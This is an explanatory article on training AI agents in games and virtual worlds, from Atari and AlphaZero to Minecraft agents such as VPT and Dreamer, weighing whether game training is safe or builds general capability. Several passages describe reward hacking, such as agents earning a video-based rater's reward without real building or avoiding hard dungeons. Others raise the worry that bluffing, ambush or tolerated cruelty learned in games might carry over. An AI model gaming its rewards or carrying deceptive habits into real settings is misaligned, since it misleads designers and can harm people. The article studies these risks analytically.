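# Training AI systems in games and virtual worlds: is it a safe or useful route to general capability?

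## What does it mean to train an AI system in a game?

Researchers have written game-playing programs since the 1950s. The textbook *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026) traces this work back to Claude Shannon, Christopher Strachey and Alan Turing, who worked out how a computer might look ahead through a board game and judge the positions it found. The programs of the past decade mostly learn to play instead of following hand-written rules for judging positions. Researchers have also moved from board games to Atari games, team video games and sandbox games such as Minecraft, where players gather materials, build and explore with few fixed goals.

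Researchers train AI systems in games largely for practical reasons. A game runs on a computer, often in thousands of copies at once, and many games calculate a score automatically. Losing a match uses up only computing time. Some researchers think enough of this experience would produce general capability. Others expect it to produce systems that are good at games and little else, or, worse, systems that are good at cheating.

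In this field, an agent is an AI system that repeatedly observes a situation, acts on it and observes the result. Its environment is the world it acts in, including the rules and any score. Training changes the agent's policy, which is the rule, usually a neural network, it uses to pick its next action from what it has observed so far.

### The loop, and the number it maximises

The Atari agents in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) show the loop in its simplest form. At each step the agent receives the image on the screen and picks a legal action (each game has between 4 and 18). It then receives a reward equal to the change in score, and a new image. It isn't told the rules or what a ball or a brick is. The points for a good move may arrive thousands of steps later.

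Reinforcement learning (RL) is training by trial and error in which actions that lead to more reward become more likely. "More reward" needs pinning down, because grabbing points now can cost points later. The usual answer is the discounted return, a sum in which each later reward counts for a little less:

R = r₁ + γ·r₂ + γ²·r₃ + … , up to the end of the game

Here r₁ is the reward at the first step, r₂ is the reward at the second, and γ (gamma), the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. Games often involve chance, and policies often choose at random among good actions, so the same policy can earn different returns each time it plays. The goal of RL is therefore to find the policy with the highest expected return, meaning the average over all the ways the game could go.

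In a three-step game with a discount factor of γ = 0.9, one route gives rewards of 1, then 0, then 5, for a return of 1 + 0.9×0 + 0.81×5 = 5.05. Another gives 3, then 1, then 0, for a return of 3 + 0.9×1 + 0.81×0 = 3.9. Training favours the first route, even though its largest reward comes last. If γ is 0.5, the returns are 2.25 and 3.5, so training favours the second route although the rewards are unchanged. Uncertainty can have the same effect. If the first route yields the 5 points only half the time, its expected return at γ = 0.9 falls to 1 + 0.81×2.5 = 3.025, and training again favours the second.

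So γ sets how far ahead rewards meaningfully affect the agent's training. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) expresses this horizon in seconds by dividing the length of one step by 1 − γ. Its agent for Dota 2, a five-against-five battle game, acted every 0.133 seconds, and a γ of about 0.9993 gave it a horizon of roughly 180 seconds. An already skilled agent won more often after its training resumed with longer horizons, up to 6–12 minutes.

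In the Atari work, the neural network outputs an estimate, for each action, of the return that would follow. After each step, the training program compares the estimate for the action taken with the reward received plus the discounted best estimate for the next screen, and adjusts the network's weights to narrow the gap. The agent acts entirely at random at first, then increasingly takes the action with the highest estimate. Even after a million frames, it still picks a random action one time in ten, because otherwise it might never find anything better than what it already does. The Dota agent's training method changes the policy more directly, by raising the probability of actions that turned out better than the network had predicted.

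The designers choose the reward, and it can differ from the game's own score. Mnih and colleagues set every gain to +1 and every loss to −1 so that the same settings would work across games, accepting that the agent could no longer distinguish large rewards from small ones. Berner and colleagues added rewards for things like collecting resources, then subtracted whatever the opposing team earned. Training produces a policy that scores well on the reward as written, so the agent may learn to earn reward in ways the designers did not intend, which is called reward hacking.

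### Where the opponents come from

In a two-sided game, an agent needs an opponent. Self-play trains the agent against copies or earlier versions of itself, so the opponent improves as the agent does.

AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, is the clearest example. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how it learns, starting from a network with random weights. Given a position, the network outputs a probability for each move and a forecast of the result. A search procedure uses both to explore continuations and produces better move probabilities. The program plays both sides this way until the game ends. The only reward is the result under the rules, scored −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw and +1 for a win. Training then adjusts the network to bring its forecast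 closer to the actual result and its move probabilities closer to those from the search, and the next game starts from this slightly better network.

A known weakness of self-play is that an agent can learn to beat its latest self while forgetting how to beat an older one. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) illustrates this with rock-paper-scissors: the agent moves from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock, beating its previous strategy each time without improving overall. Berner and colleagues guarded against this by having their agent play 20% of its training games against older versions of itself. For the strategy game StarCraft II, DeepMind needed a more elaborate safeguard, a league that included "exploiter" agents trained to find flaws in the main agents.

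### Four uses of a game

"Trained in a game" can describe very different procedures, and in one common use of games nobody trains anything.

RL from scratch is the procedure just described. AlphaZero began with nothing except the rules, the Atari agents with less than that.

Imitation learning trains a policy to copy recorded human actions. It is useful in games like StarCraft II, where an agent acting at random will not discover strategies such as building an air force. By DeepMind's count, the agent has up to 10²⁶ possible actions at each step, and it must take thousands of actions before it finds out whether it has won. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues therefore trained their network to predict each action in a collection of human replays before they used reinforcement learning. Imitation alone placed the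 network above 84% of human players.

Imitation is limited because it treats every moment of a recording as equally important. DeepMind's *Building interactive agents in video game worlds* (2022) describes a virtual playhouse where people asked agents to do things such as build a tower of blocks. An agent trained only by imitation succeeded at building towers 28% of the time. People then marked moments of progress and error in the agents' behaviour, and a second network was trained to predict those marks. Its predictions served as the reward for RL. One round of this process raised the success rate to 57%, and a second raised it to 72%, compared with 61% for human players. The reward did not depend on a game score, so RL in a game world does not require one.

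A newer approach starts with a foundation model, a large model already trained on broad data such as text and images, and trains it further on games. The survey *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes one such system, Gamer. Its developers continued a model's pretraining on about 2,400 hours of gameplay, then tuned it on about 1,000 hours of annotated play in the role-playing game Honkai: Star Rail, and finished with RL. This approach still uses imitation and RL, but the policy starts with much knowledge about the world that it didn't learn from games.

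Finally, a game can serve purely as a test. ARC-AGI-3 tests pretrained models on unfamiliar abstract games that come with no instructions, so the models must work out the rules and the goal themselves. Scores on such a test measure what a model can already do and don't show whether playing games would improve it. They also depend on the harness, the software that supplies the model's observations, tools and memory and carries out its actions. With a commercial game, it is hard to be sure that a model was never trained on it because, as Luo and colleagues note, walkthroughs and recorded play may already be in the pretraining data.

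### The specialists

The first famous results came from Atari games. The 2013 agents beat earlier methods on six of seven games and an expert human on three. Kumaran and Hassabis (2015) reported in *From Pixels to Actions* that the method beat previous machine learning methods on 43 of 49 games and reached over 75% of a professional player's level on more than half. In Breakout, the agent learned to dig a tunnel through one side of the wall so that the ball would bounce around behind the bricks.

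Next, in March 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the top Go professional Lee Sedol 4–1. According to Plaat, experts had expected grandmaster-level play to be at least ten years away. AlphaZero followed in 2017 and learned without human games. It lost none of its 100 games against the chess program Stockfish and eight of 100 against the shogi program Elmo.

AI agents did not match top human players at video games such as Dota 2 and StarCraft II until 2019. OpenAI Five beat the reigning Dota 2 world champions 2–0 and then won 99.4% of 7,257 public games. But it played with only 17 of the game's 117 heroes, hand-written scripts decided what it bought, and humans abandoned 3,140 of the games it won. AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft II agent, was tested with fewer simplifications. It played the full game on the public server, with limits on its action rate, and finished above 99.8% of ranked players.

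None of this training produced a general game player. Silver and colleagues trained a separate AlphaZero network for each of three board games. The networks shared an algorithm and almost all their settings, but no weights. The shogi network outputs probabilities only for shogi moves, so it cannot propose a move in Go. AlphaStar had a separate network for each of StarCraft's three factions. Each network also learned only from its own game, and nothing in the reward favoured skills useful elsewhere. The Atari agents shared a screen format and similar controls, which should have helped, but Luo and colleagues cite 2018 experiments in which Atari policies could fail when the same game switched to a different mode.

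The work on Dota shows how closely an agent can be fitted to one game. Because the publisher kept changing the game and the researchers kept changing the agent, about every two weeks they had to perform what they called "surgery", altering the network so that it could continue training without losing its skill. Much of that skill carried over, but engineers had to transfer it, and only to another version of the same game.

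### Four levels of carry-over

The same way of training carried over from Atari to Go. Whether a trained agent can carry over anything it learned is a separate question, usually discussed as transfer, which means better performance on one task because of training on another. The new task may be close to the training game or very different from it, and the meaning of "general capability" changes with how different the task is.

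| Level | What is new to the agent | What "general capability" means there |
|---|---|---|
| New tasks in a known game | A goal, quest or map, with familiar controls and rules | Competence across one world, beyond the tasks rehearsed in it |
| A new game | The title, and possibly its rules, controls and objectives | Working out an unfamiliar world well enough to act in it |
| Non-game reasoning | The whole kind of problem: mathematics, code, planning in text | Better inference where there is nothing to play |
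| The physical world | Real sensors, motors and objects, and no reset button | Acting competently on things that nobody simulated exactly |

Gamer's best-documented result belongs in the first row. Its developers kept two side quests out of training and measured success at verified milestones before the later training stages and again after RL. Success rose from 34.4% to 80.0% on one quest and from 47.9% to 83.6% on the other. These are large gains, but the model had already practised the game at length.

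Claims about an agent's performance in new games need more care, because two different titles may share nearly everything that matters. A held-out game is kept out of an agent's game training and used only to test it. Luo and colleagues distinguish three abilities: recognising things when their appearance changes, controlling the action when the commands change, and reasoning about changed rules. An agent that walks competently around a new shooter may have managed only the first two. It also matters whether the agent got demonstrations or extra training in the new game before the test.

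Success at what one row describes does not imply success at the others. A policy trained in a simulated copy of a robot might work on the real robot and be useless at every other game. A single network that performs many tasks is also weak evidence that learning carries over between them. Gato, a DeepMind model from 2022, handled Atari, robotics and language with a single set of weights, but it had trained on all three. Evidence of carry-over would be better performance at one because of training on another.

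### Two claims, and what would count as evidence

The claim that games are useful has a modest and an ambitious version. The modest version is that games are a laboratory for training methods, and the history above supports it well, because self-play and large-scale RL matured there. The ambitious version is that playing games makes an agent more capable in general. A high score in the training game is no evidence for that. Testing it requires comparing an agent with and without game training on a task it did not practise, at a stated level of carry-over. This comparison matters even more for foundation models, which may have been able to do the task before they played any game. Game training should also be more useful than other training data that would take the same computing time before anyone calls it a good route to general capability.

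Safety also has two parts, and the first is whether the training environment is safe. DeepMind called its playhouse a safe setting, which seems fair for agents that can only move, handle virtual objects and chat, since a clumsy agent damages only virtual objects. This kind of safety depends on whether an agent's actions can affect anything outside the game, which is much harder to determine for a model that can run code and use tools than for a policy that can only send joystick commands.

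The other part concerns the agent that training produces. Competitive games reward an agent for its opponent's losses, as OpenAI Five's reward function did explicitly, and many reward bluffing or ambush. Those tactics are fine within the rules of Dota. To find out whether learning them causes harm elsewhere, researchers would need to compare otherwise matched agents with and without such training in settings that are not games. More deception or rule-breaking by the game-trained agents would show harm, while finding no difference would show its absence only if the tests were sensitive enough to detect one.

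Both the ambitious claim and the worry about bad habits depend on whether what an agent learns in a game carries over to other settings. If nothing carries over, game training is a poor route to general capability, and its bad habits stay in the game as well. But skills can carry over without habits, and habits without skills. An agent might still navigate well in a new world but stop ambushing others, or the reverse, and a test that measures only success at the task would not show which had carried over.

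## Why use sandbox games such as Minecraft, RimWorld and Terraria?

Researchers who hope for broad skills tend to prefer sandbox games such as Minecraft to games such as chess. Chess always starts from the same position and ends in a clear result, while Minecraft generates a new landscape for every world and lets the player decide whether to mine, farm or build a castle. The researchers' case rests on seven properties of sandbox games, each linked to a claim about what an agent would learn. The evidence for some of these claims is much better than for others.

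### What each property is supposed to train

In most sandbox games a program generates the map from a number called a seed, and a different seed gives a different world. This matters because an agent that always plays the same level can memorise it. Go-Explore, a method that did very well at the hard Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, memorised sequences of actions that led back to places it had already reached, which works only if the game responds identically each time. Küttler, Nardelli and colleagues (2020), in *The NetHack Learning Environment*, tested for memorisation in the dungeon game NetHack. They trained agents on limited sets of seeds and tested them on 100 unseen ones. Agents trained on few seeds did well on those seeds and badly on the unseen ones. With at least 1,000 training seeds, the gap was narrow. Generated maps therefore push agents towards skills that work on any map. But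 all the maps come from one generator and obey the same rules, so an agent can learn that diamonds lie deep underground without learning how to investigate a world that works differently.

Long chains of dependent steps are supposed to train planning and persistence. The standard example is getting a diamond in Minecraft. The player punches a tree to get logs, turns the logs into planks, and uses the planks to make a crafting table and sticks. Planks and sticks make a wooden pickaxe, which can mine stone. The player uses the stone to make a furnace and, with more sticks, a stone pickaxe that can mine iron ore. The furnace smelts the ore into ingots, which combine with sticks to make an iron pickaxe. The player must then find diamond ore and mine it with the iron pickaxe, because a stone one would break the ore without yielding a diamond.

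That is twelve items to obtain, including the diamond. An agent with an independent 90% chance of obtaining each one would get the diamond 28% of the time. At 50% each, it would succeed about once in 4,100 attempts. The weakness of the example is that the recipes never change and anyone can look them up. A language model can produce the whole list before taking a step, so the diamond tests carrying out a plan more than making one. Faldor, Singh and Raileanu (2026) acknowledge this about their own agents in *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft*. The agents completed a chain of thirteen steps ending with the death of the Ender Dragon, the game's final boss, but Google's Gemini 4 Argon model already had extensive knowledge of Minecraft.

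Minecraft also has no single score, so an agent should have to learn to pursue whatever goal someone gives it. *MINEDOJO* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2022) introduced a suite of about 3,100 Minecraft tasks. Of these, 1,581 are "programmatic", meaning that each has a goal in English, a starting situation and a function that checks the state of the game and returns success or failure. They cover survival, harvesting, toolmaking and combat. Many are variations on a template, with different terrain, quantities or starting items, so the number overstates how many different things there are to learn.

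The other 1,560 tasks are "creative", such as building a haunted house with a zombie in it, and no simple function can check whether an agent has completed them. The researchers trained a model on Minecraft videos and their transcripts to rate how well 16 frames of play match a written description. Its ratings agreed well with human judgements on the tasks they compared. The ratings can also serve as a reward for RL, but this risks reward hacking, because footage that looks like a haunted house earns reward even if the agent has built little of one.

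Games that do keep score have a similar problem. Küttler and colleagues point out that expert NetHack players can win while keeping their score as low as possible. In *Craftax*, Matthews, Beukman and colleagues (2024) report that when they rewarded every achievement in their survival game equally, agents learned to avoid the dungeons because they usually died quickly there. The researchers then raised the reward for harder achievements to as much as eight times the reward for basic ones.

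Playing with others should teach an agent to cooperate, communicate and anticipate what they will do. Faldor and colleagues assigned no roles to their four agents, but the agents divided up the work, warned each other of dangers and retrieved items that dead teammates had dropped. However, all four ran on the same model, shared notes and had the same goal, so their cooperation is weak evidence of how an agent would deal with strangers who have different goals.

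Modifiability is useful because it lets researchers isolate the ability they want to study. *MiniHack the Planet* (2021) presents a toolkit for building small custom tasks from NetHack's monsters, objects and rules, because the full game makes it hard to study one question at a time. But researchers who modify a game risk removing its difficulty. An earlier NetHack environment removed boulders, traps, locked doors and the need to identify items, and Küttler and colleagues complain that the result was closer to Rogue, NetHack's much simpler ancestor.

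Agents can learn by imitating recordings of human play. Fan and colleagues collected more than 730,000 narrated Minecraft videos, totalling 33 years. Ordinary video usually doesn't show which keys the player pressed, so *NitroGen* (2026) extracts players' actions automatically from public videos. Its training set has 40,000 hours of play from more than 1,000 games. NetHack has a public archive of over five million human games. However, an agent trained on these recordings can repeat a solution it has already seen, as it can with walkthroughs in its pretraining data.

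Finally, failure is harmless, which should let an agent explore boldly and learn to recover from mistakes. Küttler and colleagues report that 863,918,816 simulated heroes died during their project. The four Minecraft agents died 605 times. But harmless deaths also change what counts as sensible behaviour. When the dragon got stuck, all four agents jumped into the void on purpose, because a dead player reappears at their bed and an empty arena resets the dragon. This is a sensible tactic in Minecraft, and human players use it too, but it would be a terrible habit in a robot.

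### Three different games

Minecraft's three-dimensional world is made of blocks, almost all of which players can dig up and put somewhere else. An agent that plays from the screen must therefore navigate, remember places it can no longer see and build structures that are coherent from every side. Progress follows a technology tree, in which each tool lets the player gather materials for the next. The tree continues well beyond diamonds, through a fiery dimension called the Nether and on to the End, where a dragon lives.

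RimWorld requires different skills. The player manages a handful of people stranded on a distant planet by setting work priorities and building plans, which they follow as far as their skills, traits and moods allow. The player takes direct control mainly in fights. Raids, disease and mental breakdowns occur at random. An agent would have to delegate, keep reserves and decide who gets medicine when it is scarce.

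An agent playing RimWorld would also face moral choices that rarely come up in Minecraft. The player can heal and recruit a captured raider, release them, sell them or harvest their organs. This makes the game attractive for studying how an agent treats people at its mercy. But much of the penalty for cruelty is a drop in the colonists' mood. An agent trained to keep a colony running might therefore learn how much cruelty the colony can tolerate, without learning that cruelty is wrong.

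Terraria is a two-dimensional game in which players dig, build and fight. According to Digital Trends, its base-building has less depth than Minecraft's, but its combat is more challenging and its crafting is very complex. Players progress mainly through a sequence of bosses, and Terraria Wiki's *Bosses* says that defeating one usually advances the game. For example, one early boss drops material for a pickaxe that can mine hellstone, an ore from the bottom of the world that is used to make the next pickaxe. An agent therefore needs both preparation and quick reactions, and failing at either stops its progress. The flat world makes movement simpler than in Minecraft. However, the bosses fight in recognisable patterns, which an agent might learn instead of learning how to fight.

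Almost nobody has tested these ideas in RimWorld or Terraria. AppSprout-dev's *RLE*, a small non-academic software project, has six language-model agents divide up jobs in RimWorld such as defence, medicine and research. It pauses the game, gives the agents the state of the colony, carries out their orders and scores the result on eight weighted measures. Survival counts for 25% and average mood for 15%. The score doesn't include the treatment of prisoners, so it leaves out the moral side of the game.

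The results so far are discouraging. On the project's full benchmark, which uses mock game data, a model with 4 billion parameters scored about 0.74, and so did one with 120 billion. The developers also compared their agents with an unmanaged colony in the real game. *Agents must beat unmanaged baseline*, by jkbennitt, reports scores of 0.801 for the agents and 0.830 for the unmanaged colony. The difference could easily be chance (p = 0.37), so the agents may have done no damage, but there is no sign that they helped. Many of their orders failed, for example because they planned buildings without giving coordinates.

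There is even less research on Terraria. *TerrarAI* (Koleber, 2019) is a platform built by one person that reports the state of the game, sets up starting situations, and enters and leaves worlds automatically. Koleber describes no trained agent on the project page and advises newcomers to first read a companion page called "Why Terraria Isn't the Best RL Environment". By contrast, Faldor and colleagues list more than a dozen agents, datasets and task suites in their summary of earlier work on Minecraft. Claims about what an agent would learn from RimWorld or Terraria are therefore mostly guesswork.

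### What other games add

In Factorio, the player builds automated factories and eventually a rocket, which requires a precision that Minecraft does not. Hopkins, Bakler and Khan (2025) point out in *Factorio Learning Environment* that a basic electronic circuit takes more than ten machines working together, a single rocket component takes over 60, and one misaligned machine can halt the whole factory. Their agents write short Python programs, read the output or error message, and try again. The environment has 24 set tasks and an open-ended mode in which the only instruction is to build the largest factory possible.

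The production score in that mode adds up the value of everything the factory makes and has no ceiling, so even a superhuman agent could not max it out. But agents with very different scores can have similar abilities. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the strongest of the six models the researchers tested in early 2025, had a median score of 293,206, over five times the 54,998 of Llama 3.3 70B. Yet it had reached only 28 milestones, such as making a new type of item, compared with Llama's 26. Factorio also keeps running when the agent does nothing, as *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) notes, so delays have consequences, whereas NetHack waits for the player's next move.

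NetHack adds a vast number of rules that affect one another. It has over 450 items and 580 types of monster. At one point the hero has to cross water that rusts metal weapons and ruins scrolls. A can of grease will protect the weapons, waterproof a bag for the scrolls and stop a kraken from grabbing the hero. A cursed can instead makes the hero's hands slippery, and the hero drops the weapon. People often need years to win for the first time.

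Crafter is a much simplified, two-dimensional Minecraft with a single small map and 22 achievements. Its successor, Craftax, has nine floors, 65 achievements and potions whose effects change from game to game. An agent therefore has to find out in each game which colour of potion heals, and remember it. Changing only the map would not require this, because the rules would stay the same.

### Speed, access and permission

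RL can take a huge number of steps. Küttler and colleagues trained their NetHack agents for a billion steps, and Matthews and colleagues set the same number for the main Craftax challenge. A person playing non-stop at five steps per second would need over six years to take that many. Matthews and colleagues also measured how many steps per second several environments could run on one powerful desktop computer. Dividing a billion by each speed gives the time a billion steps would take in that environment.

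| Environment | Steps per second, best case | Time for one billion steps |
|---|---|---|
| Craftax | 266,961 | about 1 hour |
| NetHack | 5,628 | about 2 days |
| Crafter | 1,580 | about 7 days |
| Minecraft (through the MineRL interface) | 133 | about 87 days |

Training in Minecraft would probably be slower than the figure implies, because the researchers could not get a learning agent to work with that interface and measured random actions instead. A hundred such computers would cut the 87 days to 21 hours. Craftax is faster because it runs both the game and the learning on a graphics processor, with up to 4,096 copies of the game at once.

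Speed makes experiments practical, but it doesn't guarantee progress. None of the agents that Matthews and colleagues trained for a billion steps made progress on the harder achievements. NetHack is also fast, but *Syllabus* (2024) reports that RL agents there still performed worse than hand-written programs and agents that copied human play.

For agents built on large language models, the model is often slower than the game. The four Minecraft agents had a program running only about 40% of the time and spent the rest reading results, thinking and writing the next program. Their win took 27 hours and cost about $520 at the model's introductory list price. If training such a team by trial and error needed 10,000 runs of that length, it would cost about $5.2 million at that price and take 31 years, unless many runs happened in parallel.

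Researchers also need access to the state of the game, to calculate rewards, check success and restart from a chosen situation. NetHack and Craftax make this easy. Commercial games often need a mod, an add-on that changes or exposes the game's workings. Either kind of access can give the agent information a human player would not have. The library used in the dragon run gave the agents information about blocks behind solid rock and the dragon's internal state, and planned their walking routes. Faldor and colleagues say that playing from the screen with a keyboard and mouse remains much harder.

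Licensing is a smaller obstacle, but it affects who can repeat an experiment. NetHack is open source, and so is the software that Küttler and colleagues built around it. The Factorio environment is free, but users must buy one licence for the game to start the servers. RimWorld and Terraria are also commercial products, so users of a free research platform would still have to buy the game. Faldor and colleagues state that neither Mojang, which makes Minecraft, nor its owner Microsoft approved their research, and they illustrate it with openly licensed textures instead of Minecraft's own. Research that uses a company's game is also subject to that company's terms and can be affected by its updates.

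### Is Minecraft complex enough for general intelligence?

Some advocates of simulated worlds argue that Minecraft is already complex enough, in principle, for a general intelligence to develop in it. They are clearly right in the sense that the game's rules put no obvious limit on complexity, since players have built working computers out of redstone, its wiring material. But complexity alone doesn't provide a way to develop a general intelligence. People have also built computers in Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off under a few simple rules, and nobody has a good plan for developing a general intelligence there.

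Sceptics reply that such worlds lack the abstractions found in human language. Words like "promise", "average" and "because" express distinctions that people developed over a very long time, and a language model can learn them from text. An agent that starts from nothing in an empty Minecraft world would have to invent them, and tasks such as chopping down trees don't require them.

Advocates respond that an agent could learn language as children do, from the people around it. Researchers could place the agent in a simulated world among adults who talk to it and to each other. This might take ten years' worth of interaction, perhaps from a thousand volunteers who each give a couple of weeks. The proposal is reasonable, but it gives up much of the original claim, because the abstractions would come from the volunteers and Minecraft would mainly provide a place for the agent to meet them.

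Existing work fits the sceptics' view better. Fan and colleagues paired their Minecraft videos with 2.2 billion words of transcript because learning everything by trial and error would be extremely inefficient. The agents that killed the dragon had already learned about the game from text. Matthews and colleagues trained an agent without language for ten billion steps in Craftax, equivalent to about 63 years of play at five steps per second, and it still did not reach the second dungeon floor. A better learning method might get further on the same experience, but 63 years is a lot of experience for a game far simpler than Minecraft.

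## How have AI agents learned to play Minecraft?

An agent that learns only by trial and error makes almost no progress in Minecraft. A player facing a tree has to hold the attack button for three seconds to collect one log, so an agent that acts 20 times a second must choose "attack" 60 times in a row. If it chooses at random between attacking and not attacking, its chance of doing this is 1 in 2⁶⁰, or about one in a billion billion, as Baker, Akkaya and colleagues calculate in *Video PreTraining (VPT)* (2022). Getting a diamond takes a proficient human about 20 minutes, or 24,000 actions at the same rate.

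Some researchers got past this by training agents on Minecraft itself, using recordings of people playing, the agents' own play, or both. Others started with a language model that already knew a lot about Minecraft and gave it a library of commands for controlling a player. The four Gemini agents that killed the Ender Dragon, in a run reported in October 2026, were built the second way.

### VPT: copying 70,000 hours of video

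To recover the missing keypresses from ordinary Minecraft videos, Baker and colleagues, who worked at OpenAI, first paid contractors to play while software recorded their keypresses and mouse movements. They used 1,962 hours of these recordings to train an inverse dynamics model, which looks at a video and infers what the player did at each moment. A policy has a harder job, as the two expressions show:

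inverse dynamics model: p(aₜ | o₁, …, o_T)

policy: π(aₜ | o₁, …, oₜ)

Here aₜ is the action at step t, and o₁ and o_T are the first and last frames of the clip. The inverse dynamics model uses frames from after the action, while the policy uses only the frames up to step t. If a block breaks in the next few frames, the player was obviously attacking it, but predicting the attack beforehand means guessing what the player wants. The inverse dynamics model needed about a hundredth as much data as a policy trained on the same recordings, and it predicted 90.6% of keypresses correctly on recordings it was not trained on.

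The researchers then searched the web and found about 270,000 hours of Minecraft video. They filtered out footage with logos, face cameras or the wrong game mode, which left about 70,000 hours. The inverse dynamics model labelled the remaining footage with actions, and a policy with half a billion parameters learned to predict each action from the frames before it. Training took about nine days on 720 graphics processors (GPUs). The policy played as a person does, from the image on the screen, with a mouse and keyboard, so it had to drag items into the right slots to craft anything.

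At this stage the agent played poorly. It chopped trees, swam and hunted animals, but it made only 0.19 crafting tables per hour of play, compared with 5.44 for the contractors. It then trained with RL, earning a reward for each item on the way to a diamond pickaxe, with larger rewards for later items. This training took about 1.3 million games of ten minutes each, or more than 20 years of play.

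The results depended heavily on the agent's starting point. An agent that began RL with random weights earned almost no reward and never learned to collect logs reliably. One that began with the video policy learned to mine iron ore and build furnaces, but couldn't smelt the iron. The best agent was also trained to imitate videos of the game's opening minutes before RL. It made an iron pickaxe in over 80% of its games, found a diamond in almost 20% and made a diamond pickaxe in 2.5%. Human players with the same goal and ten-minute limit did so in 57%, 15% and 12% of their games, respectively.

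RL could also erase what the agent had learned from the videos. While the agent is still learning to chop wood, it gets no reward for what it knows about furnaces, so training can overwrite that knowledge long before the agent has any iron to smelt. To prevent this, the researchers penalised the agent for moving too far from the video policy. Without the penalty, it never learned to make anything more advanced than a crafting table. Random exploration would almost never have found the behaviour learned from the videos, and the penalty preserved that behaviour until RL could make it reliable.

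### DreamerV3: practising inside a world model

*Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) presents DreamerV3, an agent trained without human recordings. DreamerV3 learns from its own play, but does much of its practice inside a world model, a learned model that predicts how the environment will change and can stand in for it during training.

DreamerV3 has three neural networks, which all train while the agent plays. The first, the world model, compresses each observation into a code. Given the current code and an action, it predicts the next code, the reward and whether the game will end. The second, the actor, chooses the agent's actions. The third, the critic, estimates how much reward will follow from a given situation.

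Each round of practice starts from a real moment in the agent's past play. The actor picks an action, the world model predicts the result, the actor responds to that prediction, and so on for about 15 steps. None of this happens in Minecraft. In simplified form, the imagined return is

R ≈ r₁ + γ·r₂ + … + γ¹⁴·r₁₅ + γ¹⁵·v

where r₁ to r₁₅ are the rewards that the world model predicts, γ is the discount factor and v is the critic's estimate of everything after that. (The real calculation averages over several cut-off points.) If the return is higher than the critic expected, the actions that led to it become more likely. The agent then plays more of the real game with its improved policy, and the new experience corrects the world model.

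The critic lets the agent take account of rewards beyond the 15 steps, but not very far. With the discount factor γ set to 0.997 and 20 steps per second, a reward one minute away counts for less than 3% of its value, and a diamond 20 minutes away counts for practically nothing. The agent can learn such a long task only because it earns +1 the first time it obtains each of 12 items, from a log to a diamond. By choosing these items, people in effect wrote the plan for the agent.

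The interface was also easier than VPT's. The agent saw an image of 64 by 64 pixels and received exact figures for its inventory, health and hunger. It could craft an item with a single command instead of dragging materials around a menu, and the researchers changed how blocks break so that the agent didn't have to hold a button for so long.

Under those conditions, each agent trained for about nine days on a single GPU, and all ten agents found at least one diamond within 100 million steps. No agent trained with the other methods in the comparison found any. But 100 million steps is at least 2,700 games, and an agent needed to find a diamond in only one of them to meet this standard. By the end of training, the agents found a diamond in 0.4% of games.

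Press coverage made this sound much more impressive. The headline of Shibu (2025), *Google's AI Is Getting Really Good at Minecraft*, continues "Without Being Trained on the Game", but DreamerV3 trained on the game for nine days. The article also reports that DreamerV3 could mine a diamond in under 30 minutes, as fast as a skilled human. Every game ended after 30 minutes, so any success had to be that fast, and the time doesn't show how rare success was.

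Like AlphaZero, DreamerV3 is a general method for training agents. It did well on more than 150 tasks, including Atari games and simulated robots, with the same settings, but the agent that learned Minecraft had not learned the other tasks.

### Dreamer 4: diamonds without touching the game

Hafner and colleagues found in tests that DreamerV3 depended mainly on learning to reconstruct its observations, and much less on rewards. This suggested that a world model could learn from recordings before an agent had earned any reward.

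In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) trained Dreamer 4 on 2,541 hours of the VPT contractors' recordings and didn't let it play Minecraft until training was over. They imposed this limit with robots in mind, because running a half-trained policy on a real robot can be dangerous and resetting the scene after every failure is slow.

The world model first learned to predict the next frames of a recording from the frames and actions so far. The same network then learned to predict the contractors' actions on each of 20 tasks and when they succeeded, which gave the researchers an initial policy and a learned reward. The policy then practised inside the world model. For each imagined moment, training compared the return with the critic's forecast. Actions became more likely when the return matched or exceeded the forecast and less likely when it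 fell short. Training also penalised the policy for straying too far from human behaviour.

The policy practises inside the world model, so inaccurate predictions limit how well it can learn to play. A world model trained mostly on successful play might predict success too often, making practice easier than the real game. The researchers therefore trained the world model's predictions on unselected recordings, and trained the policy to imitate only the stretches that led to success.

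The researchers also tested Dreamer 4's world model by having a person play inside it. The player completed 14 of 16 tasks, such as digging a pit, building a wall and riding a boat. In the best earlier Minecraft world model, the player completed only five, because after a few blocks the model generated large structures that nobody had built. The researchers couldn't include Genie 3, which generates worlds from prompts, because its controls are too limited for Minecraft. Dreamer 4's world model has only 9.6 seconds of memory, and items in the inventory sometimes turn into something else.

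Dreamer 4 played 1,000 one-hour games of real Minecraft from the screen with a mouse and keyboard. It made a stone pickaxe in over 90% of games and an iron pickaxe in 29%, and found a diamond in 0.7%. A fixed sequence of prompts specified which item it should pursue next. The researchers also trained Gemma 3, a general model for text and images, to imitate the recordings Dreamer 4 had learned from, and it made an iron pickaxe in 11% of games. A VPT policy trained only to imitate video got no further than sticks, apart from a few lucky finds.

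Dreamer 4 beat this VPT policy with about 28 times less data, not the 100 times less that Hafner and colleagues report. Their figure counts the 270,000 hours of video collected for VPT before filtering, but Baker and colleagues trained on about 70,000 hours. After RL, VPT found diamonds far more often than Dreamer 4, though it needed those 20 years of practice in the real game.

Dreamer 4's more important result may be that it needed few recorded actions. The researchers trained its world model on all the video but only 100 hours of keypresses and mouse movements. The model got 85% of the benefit of having all the actions on one measure of image accuracy, and all of it on another. In a separate test, the researchers included actions only from the Overworld, Minecraft's ordinary landscape. The model still got 76% to 80% of the benefit in the Nether and the End, which look completely different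 and appeared in its training only as video without actions. If this holds elsewhere, world models could learn most of what they need from ordinary video.

### Voyager: writing programs instead of pressing keys

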